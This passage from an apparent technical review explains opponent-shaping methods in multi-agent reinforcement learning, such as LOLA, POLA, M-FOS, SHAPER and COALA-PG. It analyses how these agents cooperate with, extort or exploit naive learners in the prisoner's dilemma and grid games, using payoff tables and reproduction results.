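Foerster and colleagues ran LOLA pairs 50 times in the setting where naive pairs had averaged −1.98 per round. With exact gradients, the LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and played tit-for-tat in 81.0% of cases. Naive pairs scored 20.8% on the tit-for-tat measure, but this cannot mean that a fifth of them cooperated, since their average would then have been about −1.8. The payoffs are therefore clearer evidence of cooperation than the tit-for-tat scores.

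Because exact gradients are available only in very small games, Foerster and colleagues also estimated them from batches of 4,000 simulated episodes. With these estimates, LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat in 66.4% of cases and averaged −1.17, with more variation between runs, while naive pairs still averaged −1.98.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also uses the Coin Game, in which two agents, one red and one blue, move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners collected coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

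Separate runs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma paired different kinds of learner, including a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its co-player also uses LOLA and differentiates through the co-player's update.

| Pairing | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA and naive | −1.46 | −1.46 |
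| Second-order LOLA and LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

A player does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two the other player uses. Predicting one level further doesn't help. A second-order agent, which does this, earns −1.17 against a LOLA agent, whereas ordinary LOLA would earn −1.04. Foerster and colleagues took this as encouraging evidence that LOLA might be stable among gradient-based rules, but warned that an adversary using global search might still exploit it. M-FOS, the model-free shaper of Lu and colleagues, later exploited it.

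### Is the larger share extortion?

Against a naive learner, LOLA gains 0.72 over mutual defection and the learner gains 0.46, a ratio of about 1.6. The learner does better than it would against another naive learner, but LOLA takes the larger share, which resembles extortion in the loose sense of the word. Lu and colleagues repeated the pairing and got nearly the same result, with payoffs of −1.30 for LOLA and −1.52 for the learner.

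The payoff levels fit the strict definition of extortion poorly. Against a co-player that always cooperates, any extortioner earns more than −1, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and a zero-determinant extortioner with χ = 1.6 would earn about −0.86. LOLA earned −1.28 and the learner −1.54. At the standard payoffs, these scores imply that the learner did not cooperate fully. It cooperated about 63% of the time and LOLA about 55%, with later rounds counting for less because of discounting.

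Lu and colleagues averaged payoffs over 100 updates, so early learning may explain part of the shortfall. It cannot explain all of it, because M-FOS earned more than −1 against the same learner over the same number of updates. Lu and colleagues suspect LOLA's short horizon is responsible.

Average payoffs also don't show what happened in individual runs. Suppose that a third of runs ended in mutual cooperation, 30% in extortion with χ = 3, and the rest in mutual defection. The averages would be almost exactly those that Foerster and colleagues report, but most runs would involve no extortion. A small lead in payoff could also come from a few early defections before the agent settled into tit-for-tat.

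Foerster and colleagues report payoffs for this pairing but not the policies behind them, which rules out the earlier checks for zero-determinant extortion. Meulemans and colleagues did compare policies with Press and Dyson's formula for their own learning-aware agents, and found them similar to extortion strategies. For LOLA, the evidence supports a weaker conclusion: in the prisoner's dilemma, it shapes a naive learner into more cooperation and keeps a moderately larger share. (Its play in Chicken is more aggressive, and Lu and colleagues describe it as extortionary.)

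### Where the rule breaks down

LOLA accounts for only one of the co-player's learning steps. It therefore assigns no value to a sacrifice that would bring gains only after many updates, such as slowly building up a learner's cooperation before exploiting it.

To compute ∇₂V₁ and ∇₁∇₂V₂, the agent also needs the co-player's parameters and payoffs, which a real co-player might not reveal. Foerster and colleagues had the agent estimate the parameters instead, by fitting a model of the co-player's policy to its observed moves. In the Coin Game, the share of own-colour coins then fell from about 80% to about 60%. They attribute the drop to noise in the fitted parameters, because many different sets of network weights produce the same behaviour.

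Second derivatives add further difficulty because estimates of them from sampled episodes are noisy, and computing them for a large network takes a lot of memory and time. Looking several steps ahead multiplies the memory and time needed, since each predicted step depends on the one before.

LOLA assumes its co-player is naive, which is also false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without adapting in return.

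Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA's result also depends on how the parameters encode a policy. They applied one LOLA update to each of two sets of network weights that produced identical behaviour, and got very different policies. They also re-encoded the five parameters of a memory-one policy while keeping every policy available. Given suitable settings, LOLA had reliably found tit-for-tat with the original encoding, but it never did with the new one. The 81.0% figure therefore applies to LOLA with one convenient encoding of a very small game.

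### Later gradient rules

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a general form for the shaper's gradient in methods like LOLA. The gradient is the sum of a direct term and a shaping term, and the shaping term passes through some internal state of the co-player. In LOLA, that state is the co-player's parameters. The paper's own method uses the co-player's beliefs instead, because they have few dimensions and follow a known update formula. Other methods keep the basic idea but change either the state or the step that the shaper predicts.

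POLA, the method of Zhao and colleagues, measures the size of a policy update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour. Each agent looks for a policy that maximises its return minus a penalty for changing its action probabilities, and assumes that its co-player updates in the same way. In POLA's ideal form, two encodings of the same policy lead to the same new policy. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so the practical versions approximate it with repeated gradient steps and need many simulated episodes.

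Zhao and colleagues tested LOLA and POLA on agents that remembered the full history of the game, using payoffs equivalent to the standard ones divided by three. LOLA pairs often learned to defect unconditionally, whereas POLA pairs cooperated almost all the time and still defected against an opponent that always defected. In their version of the Coin Game, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect, contrary to the earlier result, although the set-ups differ too much to compare directly.

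*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the co-player chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its action value, the return the co-player can expect after taking that action. This avoids having to predict a learning step. Player 1's policy affects those values. If player 1 defects more often after the co-player defects, the co-player's value for defecting falls, and the model predicts that the co-player will defect less. LOQA learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor. In the Coin Game, LOQA needed two hours and POLA needed eight.

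Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify the shaping term further. An action's advantage is the difference between its expected return and the average return from the same situation. Let A₁ and A₂ be the advantages for the agent and its co-player. An ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely if A₁ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ at time t with

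A₁(t) + βγ · [sum over earlier times k of γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where β sets the strength of shaping. The sum records how well the interaction has recently gone for the agent. Its sign determines whether the added term favours actions that help the co-player.

| Recent play, for the agent | Action that helps the co-player | Action that harms the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
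| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

Advantage Alignment doesn't require second derivatives. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a restrictive condition on the co-player's policy, LOLA's update also contains a shaping term made of products of the two players' advantages. This helps explain why LOLA tends to find reciprocity. In their experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment also learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models, partly because it scales to large networks.

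The policies that LOQA and Advantage Alignment found are closer to the fair case, χ = 1, than to extortion. Both methods trained agents against other agents using the same rule, so these results are weak evidence of how strongly either would extort a naive learner. Lee and colleagues also had trouble reproducing them. They reproduced LOQA's result in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code's settings. They could not reproduce Advantage Alignment's result in any of six runs, although they had to rebuild its prisoner's dilemma experiment because no code for it was available. Their results for LOLA and POLA matched the originals.

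### An update rule that a search discovered

LOLA and its successors use update formulas that people derived. Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to produce the update, resulting in DUOS, the shaper described earlier. After each match, the network takes as input how often each outcome occurred, how often the co-player cooperated after it, and the agent's own rewards and probabilities. It outputs a change to each of the agent's five probabilities of cooperating. The network is not given the co-player's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. The training objective rewards a high payoff over a "lifetime" of 100 matches, including those played while the agent is still learning, and does not explicitly reward shaping.

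The agent trained with copies of itself in 40% of lifetimes, naive learners in another 40%, and near-constant cooperators or defectors in the rest. In six further rounds, Lee and colleagues added opponents they had trained to exploit the current rule.

They then compared DUOS with versions of LOLA and POLA that model the co-player from its moves. The table shows average payoffs per round against the same naive learner over 50 matches. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1.

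| Shaper | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff | Ratio of gains over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 | 1.2 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 | 10.6 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | None (learner below 1) |

LOLA again takes a slightly larger share but earns less than it would under mutual cooperation. POLA earns well above 3 and leaves the naive learner barely better off than under mutual defection. Even a gradient method designed to produce cooperation can therefore exploit a naive learner heavily. POLA's payoffs would be compatible with a very high extortion factor, but, like LOLA's, they don't establish that it plays a zero-determinant strategy. DUOS pushes the learner's payoff below the mutual-defection level.

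DUOS behaves very differently with a copy of itself. Both agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the 50 matches and in 99.8% by the end, and pairs from separate training runs showed a similar pattern. DUOS receives no label identifying its co-player, so it must respond to differences in observed play. POLA did not show this flexibility in this test. Against a copy of itself, it scored only slightly above the lowest entrant and far below DUOS.

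The training objective partly explains why the copies cooperate. When DUOS trained against itself, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs, so exploiting the other copy brought no advantage. Against every other partner, they credited DUOS with only its own payoff. The experiment shows that one learned rule can exploit naive learners and reciprocate with its copies, but it does not show that self-interest alone would have produced both.

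DUOS also had the highest average payoff of the nine entrants in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, at 2.18 per round, but it earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings. It earned more only against the naive learner and Reciprocator, an agent that rewards itself for influencing its co-player's returns. Against LOLA it earned 2.58 to LOLA's 2.76, so it did not keep its large lead over naive learners when its co-player was also trying to shape it.

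## How did model-free opponent shaping find extortion?

LOLA calculates how its policy will affect its co-player's next learning step, so it looks only one step ahead. Lu and colleagues replaced this calculation with trial and error. Their method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), plays against a learning co-player many times and keeps the behavior that raises its long-run payoff. "Model-free" means it uses no formula for how the co-player learns.

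### The meta-game

M-FOS treats the co-player's entire learning process as a "meta-game" in which each step is a complete episode of the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Meta-game |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A round | An episode |
| State | Both players' last moves | Both players' last policies |
| Action | Cooperate or defect | The policy for the next episode |
| Reward | The round's payoff | The episode's return |

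Between steps of the meta-game, the co-player learns. A neural network called the meta-policy, with parameters ψ, chooses M-FOS's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma it takes in the ten probabilities that describe the two memory-one policies and produces five new ones for M-FOS to play next. If the co-player is a naive learner, the policies change as follows after episode t:

- M-FOS: θ₁(t + 1) is drawn from π_ψ( · | θ₁(t), θ₂(t))
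- Naive learner: θ₂(t + 1) = θ₂(t) + δ · ∇₂V₂(θ₁(t), θ₂(t))

Training adjusts ψ to maximise the sum of V₁(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)) over a "meta-episode" of 100 learning steps, starting from random policies. M-FOS never differentiates through the learner's gradient in the second line, because the learner's update is part of how the meta-policy's environment changes. The next state depends only on the two current policies and the new one M-FOS picks, so the network needs no memory in this game.

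The sum covers the whole meta-episode, so M-FOS does not have LOLA's short horizon. M-FOS can also replace its entire policy between episodes, whereas LOLA and the naive learner change theirs by gradient steps.

### Training without derivatives

Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with two general-purpose methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a genetic algorithm. With PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the meta-policy picks its next policy partly at random. PPO then raises the probability of choices that led to better returns than expected, while limiting how much the network changes at once. The genetic algorithm tests a population of 2,048 randomly altered networks and carries the best one forward.

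Neither method needs access to the co-player's learning rule, but both need a lot of training against it. When Lee and colleagues reproduced M-FOS with PPO, training took 1,024 updates of 4,096 meta-episodes each, or about 4.2 million in total. In each meta-episode, a fresh naive learner took 100 learning steps. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS separately against each kind of co-player, so their results show how well it can exploit a type of learner it has trained against, but not how it would do against an unfamiliar type.

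### Against a naive learner

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round, while the learner averaged −2.14. At the standard payoffs, these scores imply that the learner cooperated about 95% of the time and M-FOS about 40%. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same learner.

Lu and colleagues plotted how M-FOS's policy changed during a meta-episode. M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated most of the time. It then switched repeatedly between an extortion-like policy and a defecting one, and the learner's policy swung back and forth in response.

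Tit-for-tat is a good opening because the learner gains more than twice as much from each extra unit of cooperation as it would against an extortioner with χ = 3, so it learns to cooperate quickly. M-FOS gives up the larger share at first and then has a more cooperative co-player to exploit.

A simplified example shows why the shaper then does better by alternating. Suppose the learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of cooperating in every round, and takes gradient steps of the size that Lu and colleagues used. The learner starts at 95% cooperation, and the shaper alternates between constant defection and extortion with χ = 3.

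| Episode | Shaper's policy | Learner's cooperation | Shaper's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always defect | 95% | −0.09 | −2.95 |
| 2 | Extort | 87% | −0.89 | −1.63 |
| 3 | Always defect | 96% | −0.09 | −2.96 |

After episode 1 the learner's gradient points towards defection, but a single step lowers its cooperation only from 95% to 87%. Extortion in episode 2 makes cooperation profitable again, and the next step raises it to 96%. The shaper then defects. Over the first two episodes the shaper averages −0.49 and the learner −2.29. If the shaper had extorted in every episode with χ = 3, it could have earned at most −0.71. Each of the learner's steps would have improved its payoff against the policy it had just faced, but the shaper switched policies before the next episode.

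This exploitation differs from zero-determinant extortion, which can't hold a co-player below −2 or earn more than −0.5. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, call the exploitation of a co-player's learning process "dynamical" and distinguish it from the effects of fixed policies with threats, such as tit-for-tat and zero-determinant extortion.

Later reruns also found that M-FOS scored much higher than the learner, but the learner's score was not always clearly below −2. In both of their training runs, Lee and colleagues got about −0.475 for M-FOS and −2.175 for the learner, and these scores are outside both limits. Cooijmans and colleagues trained 30 models with the original code and got averages of −0.56 and −2.02. The standard error on the learner's average was 0.06, so it does not clearly differ from −2.

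An agent can take nearly all of the gains without switching policies abruptly. MeVa, the method of Cooijmans and colleagues, estimates the long-run value of each pair of policies and moves its own policy along the gradient of that value, so its policy changes only gradually. It earned −0.55 against a naive learner, which earned −2.00. In the plotted runs, MeVa adopted an extortionate policy immediately and then moved to much more extreme terms. Its final scores are at the limit of what a fixed extortioner could achieve.

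### A co-player that adapts at once

Lu and colleagues tested whether M-FOS profits only from its co-player's slow learning by training it against a "look-ahead best response" agent. Before each episode, this agent is given the policy that M-FOS is about to play and takes 1,000 gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS would have no advantage against this agent if it relied only on slow learning, but it still averaged −0.71.

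Alternating with defection no longer works here, because the co-player would anticipate the defection and defect as well, leaving both with −2 for that episode. M-FOS can do well only with a policy that makes cooperation worthwhile for a co-player who already knows it. Lu and colleagues plotted the payoffs possible against the policy M-FOS had learned, and the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. From this, they concluded that the policy approximates zero-determinant extortion. To their knowledge, M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover this kind of extortion.

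The score fits this interpretation because an extortioner with χ = 3 would earn the same score from a target that always cooperates. This is only an inference, since a higher extortion factor and a slightly less cooperative target would also give that score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article written with comments from several of the researchers, describes a policy that answers defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation most of the time. The simplest version of the χ = 3 extortioner does the same.

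A straight line alone is weak evidence of extortion at these payoffs, and Lu and colleagues did not report a fitted extortion factor or an error. The co-player's behaviour is stronger evidence. It could have secured at least −2 by always defecting. If it found a reply at least that good, M-FOS could not have reached −0.71 unless the co-player cooperated in at least 86% of rounds. Cooperation was therefore close to the best reply to M-FOS's policy. The policy passes the test that a merely lopsided strategy would fail, even if its probabilities do not satisfy Press and Dyson's equations exactly.

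M-FOS did not reach the −0.5 ceiling on extortion, possibly because a more extortionate strategy would have made the co-player's gradient too weak. With χ = 10, each unit of cooperation raises the co-player's payoff by only 0.14, so even 1,000 gradient steps might not reach full cooperation.

*AI Finds A Way* reports that the discovery surprised the researchers. The training objective did not specify any relation between the two players' payoffs. Automated search had produced extortionate behaviour before, in strategies that were trained to maximise total score and came top in a tournament run by Knight and colleagues. M-FOS was new only in that it learned a nearly zero-determinant form of extortion against a co-player that was also adapting.

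The strategy M-FOS learns depends on its objective as well as its algorithm. The Cooperative AI Foundation article reports a version of M-FOS that maximised the average of both players' payoffs instead of its own. By the end of training, it had shaped every co-player tested into full mutual cooperation.

### Where extortion is impossible

Matching pennies separates the two kinds of exploitation more clearly. Each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so cooperation produces no joint benefit for an extortioner to divide unequally. A fixed policy also can't average more than 0 against a best reply, since the co-player can always secure 0 by choosing at random.

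M-FOS won 0.20 per round from a naive learner and 0.19 from LOLA. It exploited the naive learner by leading its policy around in a cycle and anticipating each change. All of this gain came from the co-player's learning. Cooijmans and colleagues got the same two figures when they reran the code.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point with rock-paper-scissors. A shaper that cannot change its behaviour while its co-player learns has to play all three moves equally often, because the co-player would learn to beat any other mixture. To do better, the shaper must respond to the co-player's changes as they happen.

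Economic theory has the same distinction. A player's Stackelberg payoff is the most it can earn by committing to a strategy and letting the other player choose the best reply. A fixed extortioner makes this kind of commitment. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied learners that, in the long run, do about as well as the best single action in hindsight. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a player can always get at least its Stackelberg payoff against such a learner. The player can get strictly more if the learner has more than two actions and mostly chooses whichever has done best on average so far.

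*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes that extra profit as linear, which means that the total can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Deng and colleagues also found that a player can earn no more than the Stackelberg payoff against a "no-swap-regret" learner, which is one that could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. These theorems don't directly cover the naive learner in the M-FOS experiments, which takes fixed-size gradient steps through a space of policies, but they do show that exploiting a learner beyond what commitment allows is not unique to M-FOS or to gradient ascent.

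### Two training methods, one set of results

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. The appendix to the M-FOS paper shows that this required global search, as Foerster and colleagues had warned it might. The main results give only the better result from PPO or the genetic algorithm against each co-player. The table shows the results for each method separately, with M-FOS's payoff first in each pair.

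| Co-player | Trained with PPO | Trained with the genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

Lu and colleagues built M-MAML as a baseline. It learns a good starting policy, usually close to tit-for-tat, and then updates that policy as a naive learner would. Starting with a reciprocal policy did not protect M-MAML for long, because M-FOS could shape its later updates.

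When M-FOS was trained with PPO, it and LOLA settled into almost full cooperation. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA only when it was trained with a genetic algorithm. A plausible explanation is that PPO explores small variations on its current policy, and small departures from mutual cooperation with LOLA did not increase its reward. The genetic algorithm makes large random changes to the network, so it can reach a very different policy. When Cooijmans and colleagues reran M-FOS against LOLA, each player scored −1.02, which agrees with the PPO result but leaves the genetic algorithm's result unconfirmed.

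Choosing the better of two methods is reasonable for showing that LOLA can be exploited, since one successful method is enough to prove it. It is less reasonable for measuring what M-FOS will usually learn. The genetic algorithm alone supports the claim that M-FOS can earn more than −1 against all three co-players. But the naive learner still earned −1.69 against it, well above the −2 from mutual defection. M-FOS gained 1.255 over −2 and the naive learner gained 0.31, a ratio of about four to one, which a fixed extortioner could also achieve. Only PPO pushed the naive learner below −2.

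The training method also mattered in the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues found that M-FOS earned 3.13 per episode against a naive learner when they trained it with evolution strategies, another form of random search, and 0.94 when they used reinforcement learning.

M-FOS's success against LOLA also depended on training against it. Lee and colleagues' tournament included a version of M-FOS that had trained only against naive learners. Against a LOLA agent that estimated its co-player's policy from observed moves, this version averaged 1.66 points and LOLA averaged 1.53. Both did badly, since mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1.

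### Exact payoffs and visible policies

M-FOS had unusually good information in the prisoner's dilemma experiments because Lu and colleagues computed each episode's return exactly, which removed sampling noise. Khan and colleagues, who studied finite games, had to estimate returns from sampled play.

M-FOS also saw all five of its co-player's probabilities before every move in the meta-game. It didn't need to know how the learner updated its policy, but it always knew exactly where the learner stood, which makes it much easier to judge when to stop rewarding cooperation and defect. (In the Coin Game, by contrast, Lu and colleagues gave M-FOS only the record of play.)

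Lee and colleagues' tournament gives some idea of how much this information helps. They entered the standard M-FOS and a version that saw its own policy and the 20 pairs of moves from the last match, but not its co-player's policy. The table shows average payoffs against a naive learner over 50 matches.

| Version of M-FOS | M-FOS's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the learner's policy | 3.88 | 1.08 |
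| Sees only the last match's moves | 3.13 | 1.83 |

Both versions of M-FOS earned more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3, so M-FOS can exploit a naive learner without seeing its policy. But the learner's gain over mutual defection rose from 0.08 to 0.83 when M-FOS had to rely on observed moves. The original experiments gave M-FOS nearly perfect information about a simple co-player, so a shaper that has to infer its co-player's policy will probably extract less.

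## Does learned extortion carry over to richer games and language models?

In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, M-FOS had access to exact returns and its co-player's probabilities of cooperating. In a richer game, a shaper has to infer from observed moves how its co-player is learning, and cooperating may take a sequence of moves. Shapers can still exploit naive learners in these games, but the outcome often isn't extortion in the strict sense. Some learners end up worse off than they would under mutual defection, and in one game the learner earns about as much as the shaper.

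### Memory within and between episodes

A shaper can use a policy that stays fixed while its co-player learns. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a memory-one policy of this kind using two nested loops. In the inner loop, a naive learner starts from a random policy and takes 50 gradient steps against the fixed policy. In the outer loop, the shaper adjusts its five probabilities to raise its total return over those 50 steps, then meets a new learner. One version differentiates through the learner's whole trajectory. The other tries 256 slightly altered copies of the policy and moves towards those that scored higher, so it needs only the shaper's returns.

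Balaguer and colleagues tested the method on 12 symmetric two-player games. In 11 of them, it only matched the best of the alternatives, which included tit-for-tat and always defecting. It did clearly better than all of them in the prisoner's dilemma. (The alternatives did not include a zero-determinant extortioner, which would have been the obvious rival there.)

Balaguer and colleagues also tried the method on people, in a game where the shaper's goal was to maximize the group's total welfare. Four participants each put part of an endowment into a common pool, the pool grew by 60%, and the shaper divided it among them. A shaper trained on simulated learners produced higher welfare in human groups than four simpler ways of dividing the pool. The experiment involved 236 groups, but the researchers discarded 39% of the responses because random moves had replaced participants who dropped out.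 The result suggests that shaping learned in simulation can work on human learners, although this shaping was not extortion.

A fixed policy cannot exploit a learner beyond what commitment allows. SHAPER, the method of Khan and colleagues, can change its behaviour while the co-player learns. It is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. That state holds two kinds of memory:

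- History is the record of the current episode. The shaper needs it to reward or punish recent moves, as tit-for-tat does.
- Context is the record of earlier episodes against the same learner. It shows how the learner's policy is changing.

M-FOS divides these between two networks. SHAPER uses one network for both and resets its state only when it faces a new learner. It does not observe the learner's policy, and its own weights stay fixed while it plays that learner.

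Khan and colleagues compared the methods in finite games and estimated returns from sampled play. The table gives average payoffs per round when a shaper plays a naive learner, with the shaper's payoff first. The cooperation rates follow from the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma | Implied cooperation rates | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | −0.1, −2.8 | 10%, 100% | 0.9, −0.9 |
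| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 27%, 83% | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 80%, 90% | 0.0, 0.0 |
| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 0%, 0% | 0.0, 0.0 |

They say all three shapers reach "extortion-like" policies in the prisoner's dilemma, but only the Good Shepherd's scores are consistent with zero-determinant extortion. Its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of −2 is about 1.4 times the learner's. The other two shapers leave the learner with less than −2, and SHAPER also earns far more than −0.5, the most a fixed extortioner could get.

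In matching pennies, the Good Shepherd gets nothing because its policy is fixed, whereas SHAPER can use memory to track how the learner's policy is changing and change its own play before the learner adapts.

To separate the two kinds of memory, Khan and colleagues cleared SHAPER's state after every episode, which removed context but kept history. In matching pennies, this reduced SHAPER's payoff from 0.5 to 0 when episodes had two rounds. With 100 rounds per episode, the payoff stayed at 0.5 because SHAPER could observe enough of the learner's current policy within a single episode. In another test, using the prisoner's dilemma, the learner stopped learning after two episodes. Rewarding it for cooperating could then no longer change its policy, and SHAPER switched to exploiting learners that had stopped while cooperative. SHAPER averaged −0.8 with context and −1.25 without.

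### When a shaper simply plays better

In the Coin Game, each agent has a colour and loses two points when the other agent takes a coin of that colour. SHAPER averaged 4.63 points per episode against a naive learner, which averaged −3.35. Two naive learners trained together averaged 0.47 and 0.26.

Khan and colleagues call this play extortion-like because SHAPER mixes exploitation with occasional rewards. SHAPER's next coin was of its own colour about 15% of the time if neither agent had taken a coin yet, and 25% of the time if the learner had already taken a coin of its own colour. Later in training against the same learner, when the learner had been cooperating and SHAPER had not, SHAPER cooperated next about a quarter of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that the learner would probably have turned to constant defection if SHAPER had never cooperated. This is also why an extortioner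 in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates after exploiting its target.

However, the scores do not fit strict extortion. Two agents that ignore colour average about 0, and the learner scored far below that. In the prisoner's dilemma, a target can also secure at least −2 by always defecting, but the Coin Game offers no such guarantee. A faster agent can take the learner's coins whatever the learner does, so a low score may reflect poor movement rather than successful shaping.

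Khan and colleagues found that late in training, a shaper that had already played many games could suppress a new learner's learning just by reaching all the coins first. They changed the game so that each agent saw the grid centred on itself, and checked that new learners could then learn to collect coins against an experienced agent.

The remaining problem, Khan and colleagues concluded, was that very simple strategies can shape a learner in the Coin Game, which makes it a poor test of whether a method can track learning over time. The Good Shepherd has no memory of past moves in this game, yet it scored 5.44, comparable to SHAPER. An agent can often infer what has just happened from the current grid. For instance, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, one agent has almost certainly just taken the other's coin.

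They therefore also used "IPD in the Matrix" (IPD is the iterated prisoner's dilemma). Agents see only part of an 8 × 8 grid, which they explore to collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one agent catches the other in a beam, they play a round of the prisoner's dilemma, and the mix of coins each holds determines its probability of cooperating. The table shows average payoffs per episode.

| Shaper | Shaper's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
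|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| None (two naive learners) | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Every shaper greatly improved on the result for two naive learners, but none took a much larger share. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned less than the learners they shaped. SHAPER had a small lead, which disappeared when the learner had more time to adapt. In that case, SHAPER averaged 21.94 and the learner 22.40.

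SHAPER's method also differed from an extortioner's. In the first 20 episodes it picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, so the learner was left with mostly cooperate coins. The learner then earned something from cooperative encounters and learned to seek them. By taking these coins, SHAPER restricted the learner's choices, which no player can do in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

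### Assigning credit for a learner's change

Khan and colleagues found that only evolutionary search trained shapers effectively in these long games. Meulemans and colleagues identified one reason gradient methods had struggled and derived COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), a gradient rule that avoids that problem.

Reinforcement learners usually play a batch of B games in parallel and average over them before updating, so a single action by the shaper influences the update only about 1/B as much as it would with one game. But the updated learner plays in all B games. Meulemans and colleagues include this process in the meta-game, so that each step covers the whole batch and the learner updates at the end of every episode.

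A policy gradient makes an action more or less likely according to the returns that follow it. In COALA-PG, the weight on an action is

(1/B) · (this game's remaining return in the current episode) + (1/B) · (the return from all later episodes, summed over all B games).

COALA-PG differs from an ordinary policy gradient in three ways. It credits an action with later returns in every parallel game, since the learner's update affects them all. It sums the gradient terms from the B games, because averaging them would make the shaping signal vanish in large batches. It also divides the return from the current episode by B to keep immediate gains in proportion to the effects on later learning.

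For example, suppose there are 16 games, and one defection gains the shaper 1 point now but makes the learner slightly less cooperative, so the shaper loses 0.1 points in the later episodes of each game. The shaper loses 1.6 points to gain 1, so it should defect less. COALA-PG discourages the defection by giving it a weight of 1/16 − 0.1, or about −0.04. The M-FOS gradient rule encourages it, with a weight of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because it doesn't divide the current episode's return by 16. An ordinary policy gradient also encourages it, because it counts the later loss in only one game.

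Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the M-FOS rule from its published code and used it to train the same recurrent network they used for COALA-PG. Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, the M-FOS agent defected from the start and earned less than the COALA-PG agent. In a mixed population of naive and learning-aware agents, the M-FOS rule led the whole group to defect, whereas COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another. These results do not contradict the earlier success of M-FOS in this game, because Lu and colleagues used exact returns and small memory-one policies.

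### Extortion at first, exploitation at the end

Meulemans and colleagues got the closest match to Press and Dyson's formula in a simpler experiment, where they trained memory-one policies with exact gradients. As with the Good Shepherd, the shaper's policy stayed fixed while the naive learner adapted. Even shapers that started out always defecting learned to get the learner to cooperate on unequal terms.

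Meulemans and colleagues fitted the zero-determinant formula to the four learned probabilities of each of 64 trained policies by adjusting χ and φ. The formula fitted these policies well and 64 random policies badly. But random policies are an easy comparison, and tit-for-tat also fits the formula, with χ = 1, so the fit is good evidence of extortion only together with the unequal payoffs. An exact match was unlikely because the researchers trained the shaper to maximise its return over the learner's whole period of adaptation, including the early stages.

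The recurrent network trained with COALA-PG changed its behaviour as the learner adapted. Each naive learner played 20 episodes of 10 rounds. The shaper first reduced the learner's rate of defection, then exploited the learner's cooperation towards the end. This is profitable because the encounter has a fixed length, so the shaper has little to lose if the learner turns to defection near the end. M-FOS had behaved similarly, but the COALA-PG agent could use only the record of play.

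Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, a shared-resource game. Two agents move around a 5 × 4 grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Each apple is worth a point, but dirt in the river slows the growth of apples, and they stop growing once three patches are dirty. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each agent does better if the other does it. An agent can also "zap" the other, freezing it for five steps.

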